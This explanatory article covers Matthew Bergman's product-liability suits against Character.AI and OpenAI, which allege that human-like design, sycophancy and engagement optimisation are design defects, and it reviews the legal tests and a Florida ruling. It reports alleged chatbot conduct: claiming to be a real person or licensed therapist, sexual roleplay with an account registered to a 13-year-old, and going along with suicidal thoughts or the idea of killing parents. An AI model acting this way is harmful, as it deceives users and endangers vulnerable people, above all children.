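# Human-like design and sycophancy as alleged defects in Matthew Bergman's chatbot lawsuits

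## Background: suing over a chatbot's design instead of its words

Matthew Bergman is an American product liability lawyer who sues technology companies on behalf of people who say a product injured them or killed a relative. In 2021 he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm in Seattle. Since October 2024 he and his co-counsel have sued the makers of two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that people use more for conversation, friendship or romance than for tasks. The plaintiffs treat each chatbot as a product and allege that its design is defective because it passes for human, agrees with harmful ideas and encourages users to depend on it. No court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets that was published by an app maker.

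### From asbestos to autoplay

Bergman came to technology late. He had spent 30 years representing people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026). Pirate Wires counts not one internet case in his career between law school in 1989 and the autumn of 2021. That September Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal company documents, and by winter he had opened the new firm. Lewis & Clark Law School, where Bergman studied and now teaches, puts its clients at more than 2,500 and credits him with pioneering product liability as a way around Section 230. (He is also a trustee of the college, so some discount on "pioneering" is in order.)

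Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects internet companies from liability for content that other people post on their services. If a parent sues a video site because a stranger's video harmed a child, the company can answer that the stranger made the video, and that defense usually ends the case. But if the parent sues because the site automatically plays one video after another and the child could not stop watching, the claim is about a function the company built itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), Bergman takes a similar approach, challenging a platform's design and what the company told people about its safety rather than the content it hosts.

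The other obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the power of courts, as well as legislatures, to penalise speech. A damages award over a book or a song can count as a penalty, so here too a lawyer gains by pleading that a machine was badly built rather than basing the claim on the ideas in its output.

With chatbots, the First Amendment becomes a bigger obstacle than Section 230. A language model composes its own answers, so they don't fit well under Section 230's protection for "other people's content". Megan Garcia, Bergman's first chatbot client, argues that Section 230 does not apply at all, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The defendants in her case relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app is not a product. Bergman replies in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New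 Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that nobody intends chatbot output to communicate a person's thoughts. In the same article, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that if the output has no protection, governments could restrict what people learn from chatbots based on viewpoint.

A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content than a feature like autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video is. A chatbot uses words both to flatter users and to claim to be a real person. Bergman has to describe a tendency that runs through thousands of answers and trace it to choices the company made. The defence can reply that every instance of that tendency is a sentence, so the plaintiff is suing over what the chatbot said.

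### What a design defect claim must show

A design defect is a flaw in how a company planned a product that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. One cracked bottle in a sound batch, by contrast, has a manufacturing defect. Liability for a design defect is usually strict, meaning the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending the doctrine to social media, traces the rule to mass production. Buyers no longer dealt with the maker, so they often had no contract to sue on, and they could rarely find the careless act in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers could foresee the dangers and insure against them, and should therefore bear the cost.

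States differ on how a plaintiff proves the defect. Most of Bergman's chatbot suits are in California, and the first was in Florida.

California's rule on design defects comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader. It gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury decides whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury decides whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product. *Barker* also helps plaintiffs with an unusual rule that once they show the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the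 benefits outweigh the risks.

The consumer expectations test may cover few chatbot claims. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for products that people know well enough from everyday life to judge how safe they should be. People expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but it is much less clear what an ordinary person in 2024 expected of a chatbot after three months of nightly conversation.

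Florida's leading case is *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), which concerned asbestos. The Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and declined to adopt the stricter approach of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that approach, a plaintiff must generally prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version that the maker could have sold instead. In Florida, either side may still offer evidence about alternative designs.

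So neither state formally requires an alternative design for every claim, but in practice plaintiffs will want one. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which gives the view of a firm that defends companies, predicts that these claims will depend on evidence of feasible alternatives and that general arguments about engagement won't be enough. Plaintiffs have proposed alternatives such as refusing all discussion of self-harm and automatically ending a conversation in a crisis. They allege that companies had such features available and left them out, or removed them for business reasons.

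Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A plaintiff must connect a specific feature to a specific injury. Defendants will point to the user's earlier mental illness, other troubles in their life, and anything they did to get past the safeguards. Arnold & Porter compare this with tobacco and drug litigation, where proof that a product was risky in general did not settle whether it had harmed the plaintiff. State law can add further requirements. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because New York requires a physical injury for product liability.

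Bergman and his co-counsel usually plead other claims alongside strict liability, and the differences matter for interpreting the results. In a negligence claim, the jury considers whether the company owed the user a duty of care and acted as a reasonably careful company would. A product can be dangerous even if its maker took every reasonable care, so strict liability may succeed where negligence fails. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. This claim can succeed even if the design is otherwise acceptable. The defence can argue that the risk was unknown at the time or obvious to anyone, or that the user would have carried on despite a warning. A line in the terms of service may not help the company much, since these disputes often depend on when a warning appeared, how visible it was and how often users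 saw it.

### The record in the social media cases

Bergman used his method at length against social media companies, with mixed results, before applying it to chatbots. In California, hundreds of families' claims against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube went into a coordinated proceeding, which places similar lawsuits before one judge. The plaintiffs' master complaint was 300 pages long and listed 13 causes of action. The safer designs they proposed included robust age verification, effective parental controls and default limits on session length.

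In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims. She held that a social media platform is not a "product" because it is intangible and people use it in such different ways that neither test for a design defect fits. She let the negligence claims proceed, finding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. She also allowed a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed dangers.

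Other judges took different views on whether a platform is a product. According to SCOCAblog, the court in the parallel federal litigation declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each function was distributed and used like a tangible good. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case over teenagers who bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. Another California court found Facebook closer to a service. The function-by-function approach best fits Bergman's chatbot lawsuits because his clients object to particular features and do not need a ruling on chatbots as a class.

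K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first of the California cases to reach a verdict. She blamed a childhood addiction to social media for worsening her mental health problems. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jurors awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay.

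Bergman represents K.G.M., but Mark Lanier was her lead attorney at trial. Because Kuhl had already removed the product claims, the jury never decided whether a platform can be a defective product. The verdict is good evidence that a plaintiff can win over design, but it gives little support to the strict liability theory that comes first in the chatbot complaints.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned away an early appeal by Meta in the federal litigation. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges said Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. That matters to plaintiffs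 because a company that cannot appeal at the outset may have to hand over its internal documents before it can appeal.

A second Los Angeles trial might have tested the theory again. Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

### Three design traits

The social media plaintiffs complained of feeds, notifications and autoplay. Three other terms come up throughout the chatbot suits.

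Anthropomorphic design means giving a system human traits, such as a name, a voice, hesitations or professed feelings, that lead users to treat it as a person. A customer service bot called Sophie that writes "hmm, let me check that for you" is a mild case. The chatbot plaintiffs cite anthropomorphic design in their failure-to-warn claims as well as their design-defect claims. They argue that a humanlike manner hides the risks because users believe they are getting empathy and reliable advice.

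Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a chatbot might call a user's plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant bold and inspiring, without asking about the restaurant's finances. The plaintiffs allege that companies trained their models to keep conversations going by affirming what users say, and that this training also leads the models to affirm the thoughts of a person in despair.

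Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product based on how much people use it or come back to it. For example, a language-learning app might keep sending frequent reminders because they bring more people back each day, whether or not those people learn more. The chatbot suits allege that this results in emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot for closeness or support that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop.

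### Bergman's chatbot suits

His most frequent partner is the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group under Meetali Jain that now goes by Tech Justice Law. The main filings up to October 2026 are these:

- **22 October 2024:** *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida, over the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Co-counsel: Tech Justice Law Project.
- **9 December 2024:** a suit in federal court in Texas by two parents on behalf of their children, again against Character.AI's maker. ABA Journal names Bergman as the lawyer who filed it.
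- **September 2025:** three more suits against the same company, including *Montoya*, which Moen dates to 15 September in federal court in Colorado.
- **6 November 2025:** seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state courts in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern deaths and three have living plaintiffs, according to Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). Co-counsel: Tech Justice Law Project.
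- **12 May 2026:** a suit by parents who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's death, which appears in Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*. Co-counsel: Tech Justice Law and a Yale Law School project.
- **June 2026:** *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a mother's suit over her daughter's suicide, the subject of Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026). Co-counsel: Tech Justice Law and the firm Susman Godfrey.
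- **1 July 2026:** a suit against OpenAI for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. Co-counsel: Tech Justice Law.
- **October 2026:** *Habib v. OpenAI*, over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced it on 16 October together with two suits that it filed with another firm, McKool Smith, and without Bergman. Co-counsel in *Habib*: Tech Justice Law.

The best-known ChatGPT case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is not one of Bergman's. The parents filed it on 26 August 2025 with the firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project as their lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

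## October 2024 to September 2025: what the Character.AI complaints call defective

Megan Garcia's suit of October 2024 became the model for the later ones. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 at age 14, after using Character.AI for ten months. The 93-page *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Bergman, Marquez-Garrett, Draper and colleagues, 2024) makes eleven claims against Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had left Google to start the company, and Google hired them back in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a licence to their models. No jury has considered the allegations.

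Several of the allegations depend on how the app works. A user creates a "character" by filling in a form with a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. If the creator makes the character public, anyone can chat with it, and the creator never sees those chats. The company's language model writes all of the character's messages except the greeting.

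### Human traits

In the 1960s, a simple program called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist well enough to convince many people that it was one. Researchers now call the tendency to attribute human intelligence to conversational machines the "ELIZA effect." Garcia alleges that Character.AI set out to produce this effect because it keeps users chatting, and that the company knew children were especially prone to it.

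The Garcia complaint lists the features that allegedly make the chatbot seem human. The chat window looks like a messaging app, and three dots appear while the bot composes a reply, as if a person were typing. Replies contain stutters, "Uhm" and "Heh". From November 2023, paying users could hear characters speak in realistic voices. Two-way voice calls followed in June 2024, after Sewell's death, so they cannot have harmed him. The lawyers also count the model's ability to understand misspelled messages as a human trait, which is unconvincing because search engines have handled typos for years.

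Their best document on this point is a Google research paper about LaMDA, an earlier language model. In it, Shazeer, De Freitas and their colleagues wrote that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the system is not human. That helps Garcia show that the founders knew of the danger, as a failure-to-warn claim requires. It also weakens any defence that a disclaimer was enough.

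The lawyers borrow a distinction from Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group. Low-risk anthropomorphic design makes a technology more useful while deceiving people as little as possible. High-risk design adds little or no usefulness but can make people believe the system has human qualities, a belief the company can then exploit. The lawyers place Character.AI in the high-risk class in one sentence, without going through its features individually. Doing so would have given mixed results. The typing dots add little, since a spinning wheel would serve as well. But a nervous stammer, which would be useless on a bank's help page, is part of what people want from a story about a nervous character. How much of the design counts as high-risk therefore depends on whether one accepts fiction as a legitimate use of the product.

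### Claims to be a real therapist

Sewell chatted with at least two characters that presented themselves as sources of mental health support. One called itself a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and had logged 27.4 million chats by 30 August 2024. That figure doesn't measure how many users believed the character was a licensed therapist.

The plaintiffs' own test relates more directly to whether users believe a character is human. On 15 August 2024, a tester opened an account with a birth date that made the user exactly 13. The app featured a character called "Mental Health Helper". When the tester asked whether it was a real doctor, the character replied that it was a real person and not a bot.

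At the time, the app displayed "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small type. Garcia argues that users could hardly see this line and that the bots contradicted it. The contradiction is the more serious problem because larger type would not fix it.

Garcia's lawyers say Character.AI "programs" its characters to claim to be human, but they produce no instruction telling the characters to do so. The characters may instead claim this because a model that has learned to stay in character answers as the character would. The difference matters a good deal for Garcia's claim that the company acted intentionally, but little for strict liability, because the company sold the design either way.

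Harm may not require deception, either. The lawyers quote Shazeer saying that users describe talking to "a video game character who is now my new therapist". Users who say this know they are talking to a bot and rely on it anyway.

### Sexual roleplay with a test account

The tester used an account registered to a 13-year-old, spent just under an hour with characters that the app recommended, and recorded the screen. The lawyers allege that the bots engaged the supposed child in sexual roleplay, and attach two transcripts. In one, the "child" wrote 80 words and the bot wrote 4,135. The app's filter displayed eight warnings that the bot had generated inappropriate content, but the chat continued.

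The word count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Character.AI's bots tend to answer a short message with a long passage of narration, and an innocent adventure story could be just as lopsided. The lawyers also acknowledge that the bot began the sexual content in some tests and joined in after the tester flirted in others.

The eight warnings are harder to explain away because the company had software that could recognise the content and knew the user's stated age, yet it flagged individual replies and let the conversation continue. The test may understate what Sewell encountered, since the complaint also alleges that the company changed its settings in July 2024, after his death, and that users complained the app had been far more graphic before.

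### Sewell Setzer's dependence

Sewell started using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. According to the Garcia complaint, he was spending more time alone in his bedroom by early summer and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices, and once he opened a new account on his mother's computer. His school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up. Late that year he began paying the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card meant for snacks.

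Most of his chats were with characters named after figures in *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them, and that he and the character both became depressed when they were apart. This entry is the complaint's closest link between human-like design and dependence, because in it he attributed feelings to the bot.

His parents took his phone away again on 23 February 2024, after trouble at school. He found it five days later. Garcia alleges that the character had earlier kept returning to the subject of suicide after he raised it. She also alleges that in his last exchange before his death, the character encouraged him to join it.

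If the account is accurate, it closely fits the definition of emotional dependence. It is less certain that the app caused his decline, since a boy who is already withdrawing may turn to a chatbot for that reason. Sewell saw a therapist five times in late 2023. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media. The therapist also thought some kind of addiction was behind the decline, which the lawyers cite as proof that the app was responsible. This opinion is reasonable evidence that Sewell was using something compulsively, but it does little to show which product was to blame.

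Character.AI users can rewrite a bot's replies, and some of Sewell's surviving chats are labeled "edited". Garcia's lawyers say they cannot tell whether the original replies were better or worse, and that the company should have them.

### Do the tests show sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a minor theme in Garcia's suit. Her lawyers say that it compounds children's vulnerability, and they describe it as the result of training models to be helpful and polite. The evidence they attach to it comes from three characters that a tester created in June 2024:

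- "Beth Dutton" had an instruction never to become romantic or sexual. It became romantic within a few exchanges.
- "Maggie Lawson" had an instruction never to tell stories. Asked for a story about Montana, it told one immediately.
- "Clean Talker" had an instruction never to swear. Asked for a list of swear words, it supplied one. In a fresh chat it was more reluctant but still gave some.

In the Maggie and Clean Talker tests, the model followed the latest request over a standing instruction. That resembles sycophancy, but the tester didn't ask the model to endorse anything false or harmful, and the story about Montana was harmless. The same tester wrote the instruction and made the request, so the model would have been obeying its user either way. For Beth Dutton, the lawyers point to a different cause, sexually explicit training data. Each test was also run only once or twice, and the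 system's answers vary from chat to chat, as Clean Talker's did. A proper test of sycophancy would have users state opposite opinions and check whether the model agreed with both.

The tests do support the argument that if a creator's instructions don't control a character, the company can't easily blame the creator for what the character does.

The complaint gives a better example of sycophancy under the heading of inadequate warnings. A tester posing as a minor wrote about no longer wanting to be here. The bot first treated the idea as dangerous, then went along with it.

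### Why engagement would pay

In the social media cases, the motive was easy to explain because more time on the app meant more advertising. Garcia's lawyers concede that Character.AI did not appear to be built around advertising, though a sentence about "advertisers who benefit" looks like a leftover from the social media suits. In 2024 they argued that the company wanted data, because human-like bots keep people talking, the chats become training material, and the better model is worth more to a buyer such as Google. The company had described a similar "closed-loop strategy" of feeding usage data back into training.

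They support the theory by comparing the service's costs with its subscription fee. Running the service cost $30 million a month, and about 139,000 people subscribed, so it cost a little over $215 per subscriber per month, against a fee of $9.99. At that fee, subscriptions brought in roughly $1.4 million a month, less than 5 per cent of costs.

The fact that subscriptions did not cover the company's costs does not show that data did, because many start-ups lose money for years in the hope of charging customers later. Shazeer said in May 2023 that this was the plan. Google's $2.7 billion is better evidence that something was valuable, but Google was also buying the founders' labour. The lawyers plead the value of the data "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet have proof. They cite no internal record showing that the company trained or selected its models based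 on how much time users spent with them, so the allegation that it optimised for engagement rests on motive.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October 2026 that the company had gone bankrupt after the lawsuits and "significant revenue struggles". The bankruptcy supports the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence of what the data was worth, since Google already had its licence.

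### The safer designs

Garcia's lawyers give two overlapping lists of alternative designs. The table combines them, with an estimate of what a roleplay app would lose by adopting each design.

| Proposed change | Cost to the product |
|---|---|
| No "I", "me" or "mine" | Ends most roleplay |
| No "um", expressions of emotion or personal opinions | Ends most roleplay |
| No personal anecdotes implying a life outside the app | Rules out most characters |
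| Remove human-like features altogether | Ends roleplay |
| Identify as an AI when asked | A brief break in the story |
| No typing dots or messaging-style window | Almost none |
| No human-sounding voices | Moderate; the app ran without them until late 2023 |
| Prominent warnings and disclaimers, and no marketing as safe for 12-year-olds | Little, beyond some young users |
| Reporting tools, parental controls and protective defaults | Little |
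| Explicit material for adults only | Little |
| Adults-only access | None for adults, but the loss of a young audience |
| Compulsory subscription as an age check | The loss of most users |

The company could most easily argue that the strictest proposals against human-like design would end its product. The less drastic proposals, especially having the chatbot answer honestly when asked "are you real?", would have dealt with chatbots that posed as therapists without restricting fiction.

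The compulsory subscription is an odd inclusion, because Sewell was a paying subscriber and it would not have kept him out. In a footnote elsewhere, the lawyers say they are not alleging that such measures are adequate. More surprisingly, neither list includes a change to training that would make the model less agreeable. Filters for self-harm content appear only among the remedies Garcia asks the court to order.

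### What the Texas families added

The Texas suit of December 2024 concerns J.F., a 17-year-old boy with autism, and B.R., an 11-year-old girl. J.F.'s mother, Doe (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project reuse much of the Garcia text in *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) and ask the court to take the app offline until the company fixes it.

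The lawyers' main addition is a fuller account of sycophancy. J.F. complained to the bots about his parents' limits on screen time. When he called his parents overprotective "to a degree", a character answered that they were "way too protective". The lawyers allege that replies like this escalated his anger and that one bot eventually suggested killing his parents could be an understandable response. They blame "preference alignment", which means training a model towards the answers people prefer. This account is much closer to real sycophancy than the story about Montana. But the lawyers cite a magazine essay on addictive AI as their authority and offer no evidence of how Character.AI trained its model.

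Some of J.F.'s chats don't fit the sycophancy theory. One character mocked him, and another urged him to call a hotline before hurting himself. The lawyers also allege that a bot introduced him to self-harm when he had not asked about it, whereas a sycophantic model follows the user's lead.

In the lawyers' own tests that November, a "Psychotherapist" character claimed 14 years of practice and a degree from Copenhagen. Another character, posing as an attorney, praised a tester's skill at embezzlement, a clear example of flattery against a user's interests. There is much less evidence about B.R. Her mother alleges that B.R. started using the app at nine and encountered sexualised content for almost two years, but the complaint quotes none of her chats.

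### The Colorado and New York suits

Of the three complaints that Bergman's firm filed with McKool Smith in September 2025, two were in Colorado and one in New York.

The first Colorado case concerns Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13 in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell's death. She felt isolated when she began confiding in a chatbot named Hero, according to her parents' account in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). Social Media Victims Law Center alleges that she told the bots several times that she planned to take her life and that the company offered no help. Her parents also described the alleged motive in new terms, claiming that the defendants cut her off from family and friends "by design, and for market share", as quoted by IBTimes UK.

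Bergman's firm added emojis and deliberate typos to its list of the chatbots' human traits. It also argued that familiar figures from anime, Harry Potter and Marvel earn children's trust before any conversation starts. Unlike the complaint about "Uhm", this argument is about which characters Character.AI offers, not how they talk.

The New York plaintiff, "Nina", attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app in December 2024. She survived and, according to the firm, is back to her old self without it. Recovery after stopping is somewhat better evidence that an app caused harm than decline after starting, though one case cannot rule out other explanations. The case also suggests that abruptly removing the app can be dangerous.

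Nina's family accuses Google of fraud over the app's age rating in the Play Store. In the other Colorado case, the parents of "T.S." had used Google's Family Link controls and vetted every app she requested. They discovered in August 2025 that she had been using Character.AI anyway, which casts some doubt on parental controls as a safer design.

### Character.AI's answers and safety changes

Character.AI's factual defence starts with its disclaimer. By 3 November 2024, the company had replaced the old disclaimer with a plainer one that told users the bot was not a real person and that they should treat what it said as fiction. According to the Texas complaint, a bot then told a tester that it was real and that the notice might be "something new they're testing".

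Another answer is that users make the characters. The company calls these users "developers" and shows their names beside the greetings they write. This answer has some force, because a user who labels a character a licensed therapist wrote that falsehood. But the company's model generated the reply claiming to be human, and the app featured "Mental Health Helper" on a new account registered to a 13-year-old.

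Character.AI's age rating in Apple's App Store rose from 12+ to 17+ around July 2024. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced new safety measures, including protections around suicide and self-harm. A week later, reporters at the technology news site Futurism found that the suicide-prevention notice rarely appeared and that they could ignore it and keep chatting. After the September 2025 suits, a spokesperson told IBTimes UK that the company worked with teen safety experts.

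Character.AI made its largest change in November 2025, when it banned users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters. The ban was a version of the adults-only access Garcia had proposed 13 months earlier, and it left the human-like design in place for adults. Federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective, but a court may admit it to show that the change was feasible if the company disputes its feasibility.

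Some evidence suggests that the later product is safer. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general describes in a separate suit, though only one reporter tried. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any bankruptcy sale of the company. They warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

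## May 2025 to December 2026: the court's ruling, the settlements and the ChatGPT suits

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Megan Garcia's suit go ahead after the defendants asked her to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) doesn't establish what Character.AI did to Sewell Setzer. The order matters because Conway had to consider whether a chatbot can be a product and whether its output is speech, and very few judges had faced either question.

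### A product, up to a point

Florida's courts apply strict liability to "products" without defining the word. The Restatement they follow gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere have generally refused to treat ideas, images or text as products. In one case Conway cites, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring the player who stabbed her son. The court held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

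She relied on two Florida cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case called the app a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it conveyed. *T.V. v. Grindr* concerned, among other things, a dating app's lack of age detection. Neither is a strong precedent, because *Brookes* is a state trial court's ruling and *Grindr* is a recommendation that the court had not adopted when the parties ended the case.

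Conway concluded that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She treated sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. She counted the missing age checks and reporting tools as design, along with the lack of any way to exclude indecent material. She also counted the characters' human mannerisms as design, which is more surprising because a stammer or an "Uhm" reaches the user in the same stream of text as everything else the bot writes.

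The placement was deliberate. In the part of the order about Google, Conway also calls the model's anthropomorphic nature an "alleged defect". She found that Garcia had properly pleaded, under Florida's deceptive-practices law, that "anthropomorphic design decisions" harmed Sewell. She also noted that Garcia never alleged Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, which weakens the allegation about those characters in his case. She never mentions sycophancy, which Garcia's lawyers had barely emphasized.

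She allowed the claims on the ground that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Applied broadly, that reasoning would erase her own distinction, since every sentence a chatbot produces is possible only because of its design. A later judge may want a narrower test, such as whether the company could change the feature without changing the message. The table shows that test, which is not Conway's, beside her own sorting.

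| Alleged defect | Where Conway puts it | Could it change without changing the message? |
|---|---|---|
| No age checks | Design | Yes |
| No reporting tools | Design | Yes |
| No way to exclude indecent material | Design | Only by removing some messages |
| Stammers, "Uhm", typing dots | Design | Yes, more or less |
| Claims to be a real person or therapist | Deceptive practice | No |
| Sexual conversations | Content | No |
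| Remarks about suicide | Content | No |
| Agreement with harmful ideas | Not mentioned | No |

Sycophancy does poorly on this test, because making a chatbot less agreeable changes what it says. A plaintiff can reply that the defect is the tendency to agree, which training produced before the user typed anything. That argument is reasonable, but it does not appear in Conway's order.

The only claim she dismissed outright was intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in front of her. The strict liability, negligence and failure-to-warn claims survived. Google remained a defendant, as an alleged component maker and accomplice.

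### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Garcia's lawyers answered that a company cannot assert its users' rights. Conway disagreed, comparing Character.AI to a beer seller who had once been allowed to assert the rights of men under 21.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has ruled are protected. Conway thought the company had not explained how its characters were similar in the ways that qualify games for protection, such as communicating ideas through plot and dialogue. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are "hateful".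 Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", but she did not rule that it isn't, and the company could have tried again with more evidence.

Conway allowed Garcia's lawyers to try to prove that the language model is a defective product. The lawyers somewhat overstated this win. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes Conway as reaching the core issue of whether the model is a defective product.

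The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed a brief that June supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal. FIRE (2025) argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training material and tune the model towards the output they want, and that users do so when they steer it with their prompts. It argues that a conversation with an actor playing a *Game of Thrones* character would plainly be speech, so a conversation with a chatbot playing one should be too. FIRE adds that people are already suing AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement and therefore speech. It also shares Becca Branum's worry about censorship, and gives the example of a ban on chatbots criticising officials.

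FIRE also disputes the distinction between design and content. It quotes a federal judge in Illinois who rejected a similar argument about video games, comparing it to claiming that a ban on cliffhanger chapter endings would not affect a book's content. The comparison fits anything a chatbot writes to keep the user talking.

Bergman had already argued for the plaintiffs that nobody intends the chatbot's output to express anything, which answered FIRE's main point before FIRE made it. Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but she still required the output to be expressive.

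This answer conflicts with the rest of Garcia's case, as FIRE noted. It quotes her allegation that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. The more convincingly she shows that the company shaped how its characters talk, the more their talk looks like the company's expression. But if nobody chose the words, it is harder to call them a design choice.

Garcia could lose that argument and still win her case, although FIRE calls the speech question dispositive. The law punishes some speech, including fraud and defamation, and a bot's false claim to hold a therapist's licence is not obviously better protected than a person's. FIRE has a stronger argument in the older cases where courts refused to hold broadcasters and musicians liable for harm their work allegedly inspired. But those works were the same for everyone, whereas Character.AI's model wrote its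 replies for one boy, using what he had just told it.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

According to Moen's docket review, the parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, and the claims were then dismissed with prejudice, meaning the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. No jury heard the claims, and the settlement left no finding that the design was defective or caused a death. Conway's order remains one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and judges in other states may follow or ignore it.

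Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company's notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says the company wants a court-supervised sale and will wind the service down if no suitable buyer appears. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bankruptcy generally freezes other suits against the company and leaves those plaintiffs to seek payment alongside its creditors, which makes a trial over its design even less likely.

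### Seven suits against OpenAI

By then Bergman's main target was ChatGPT. The seven suits of 6 November 2025 concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the plaintiffs look quite different from the Character.AI families. According to Tech Justice Law, only one of the seven users, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, was a minor, and the others were between 23 and 48. Social Media Victims Law Center says they had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, recipes, work or spiritual guidance, and none had asked for a fictional companion.

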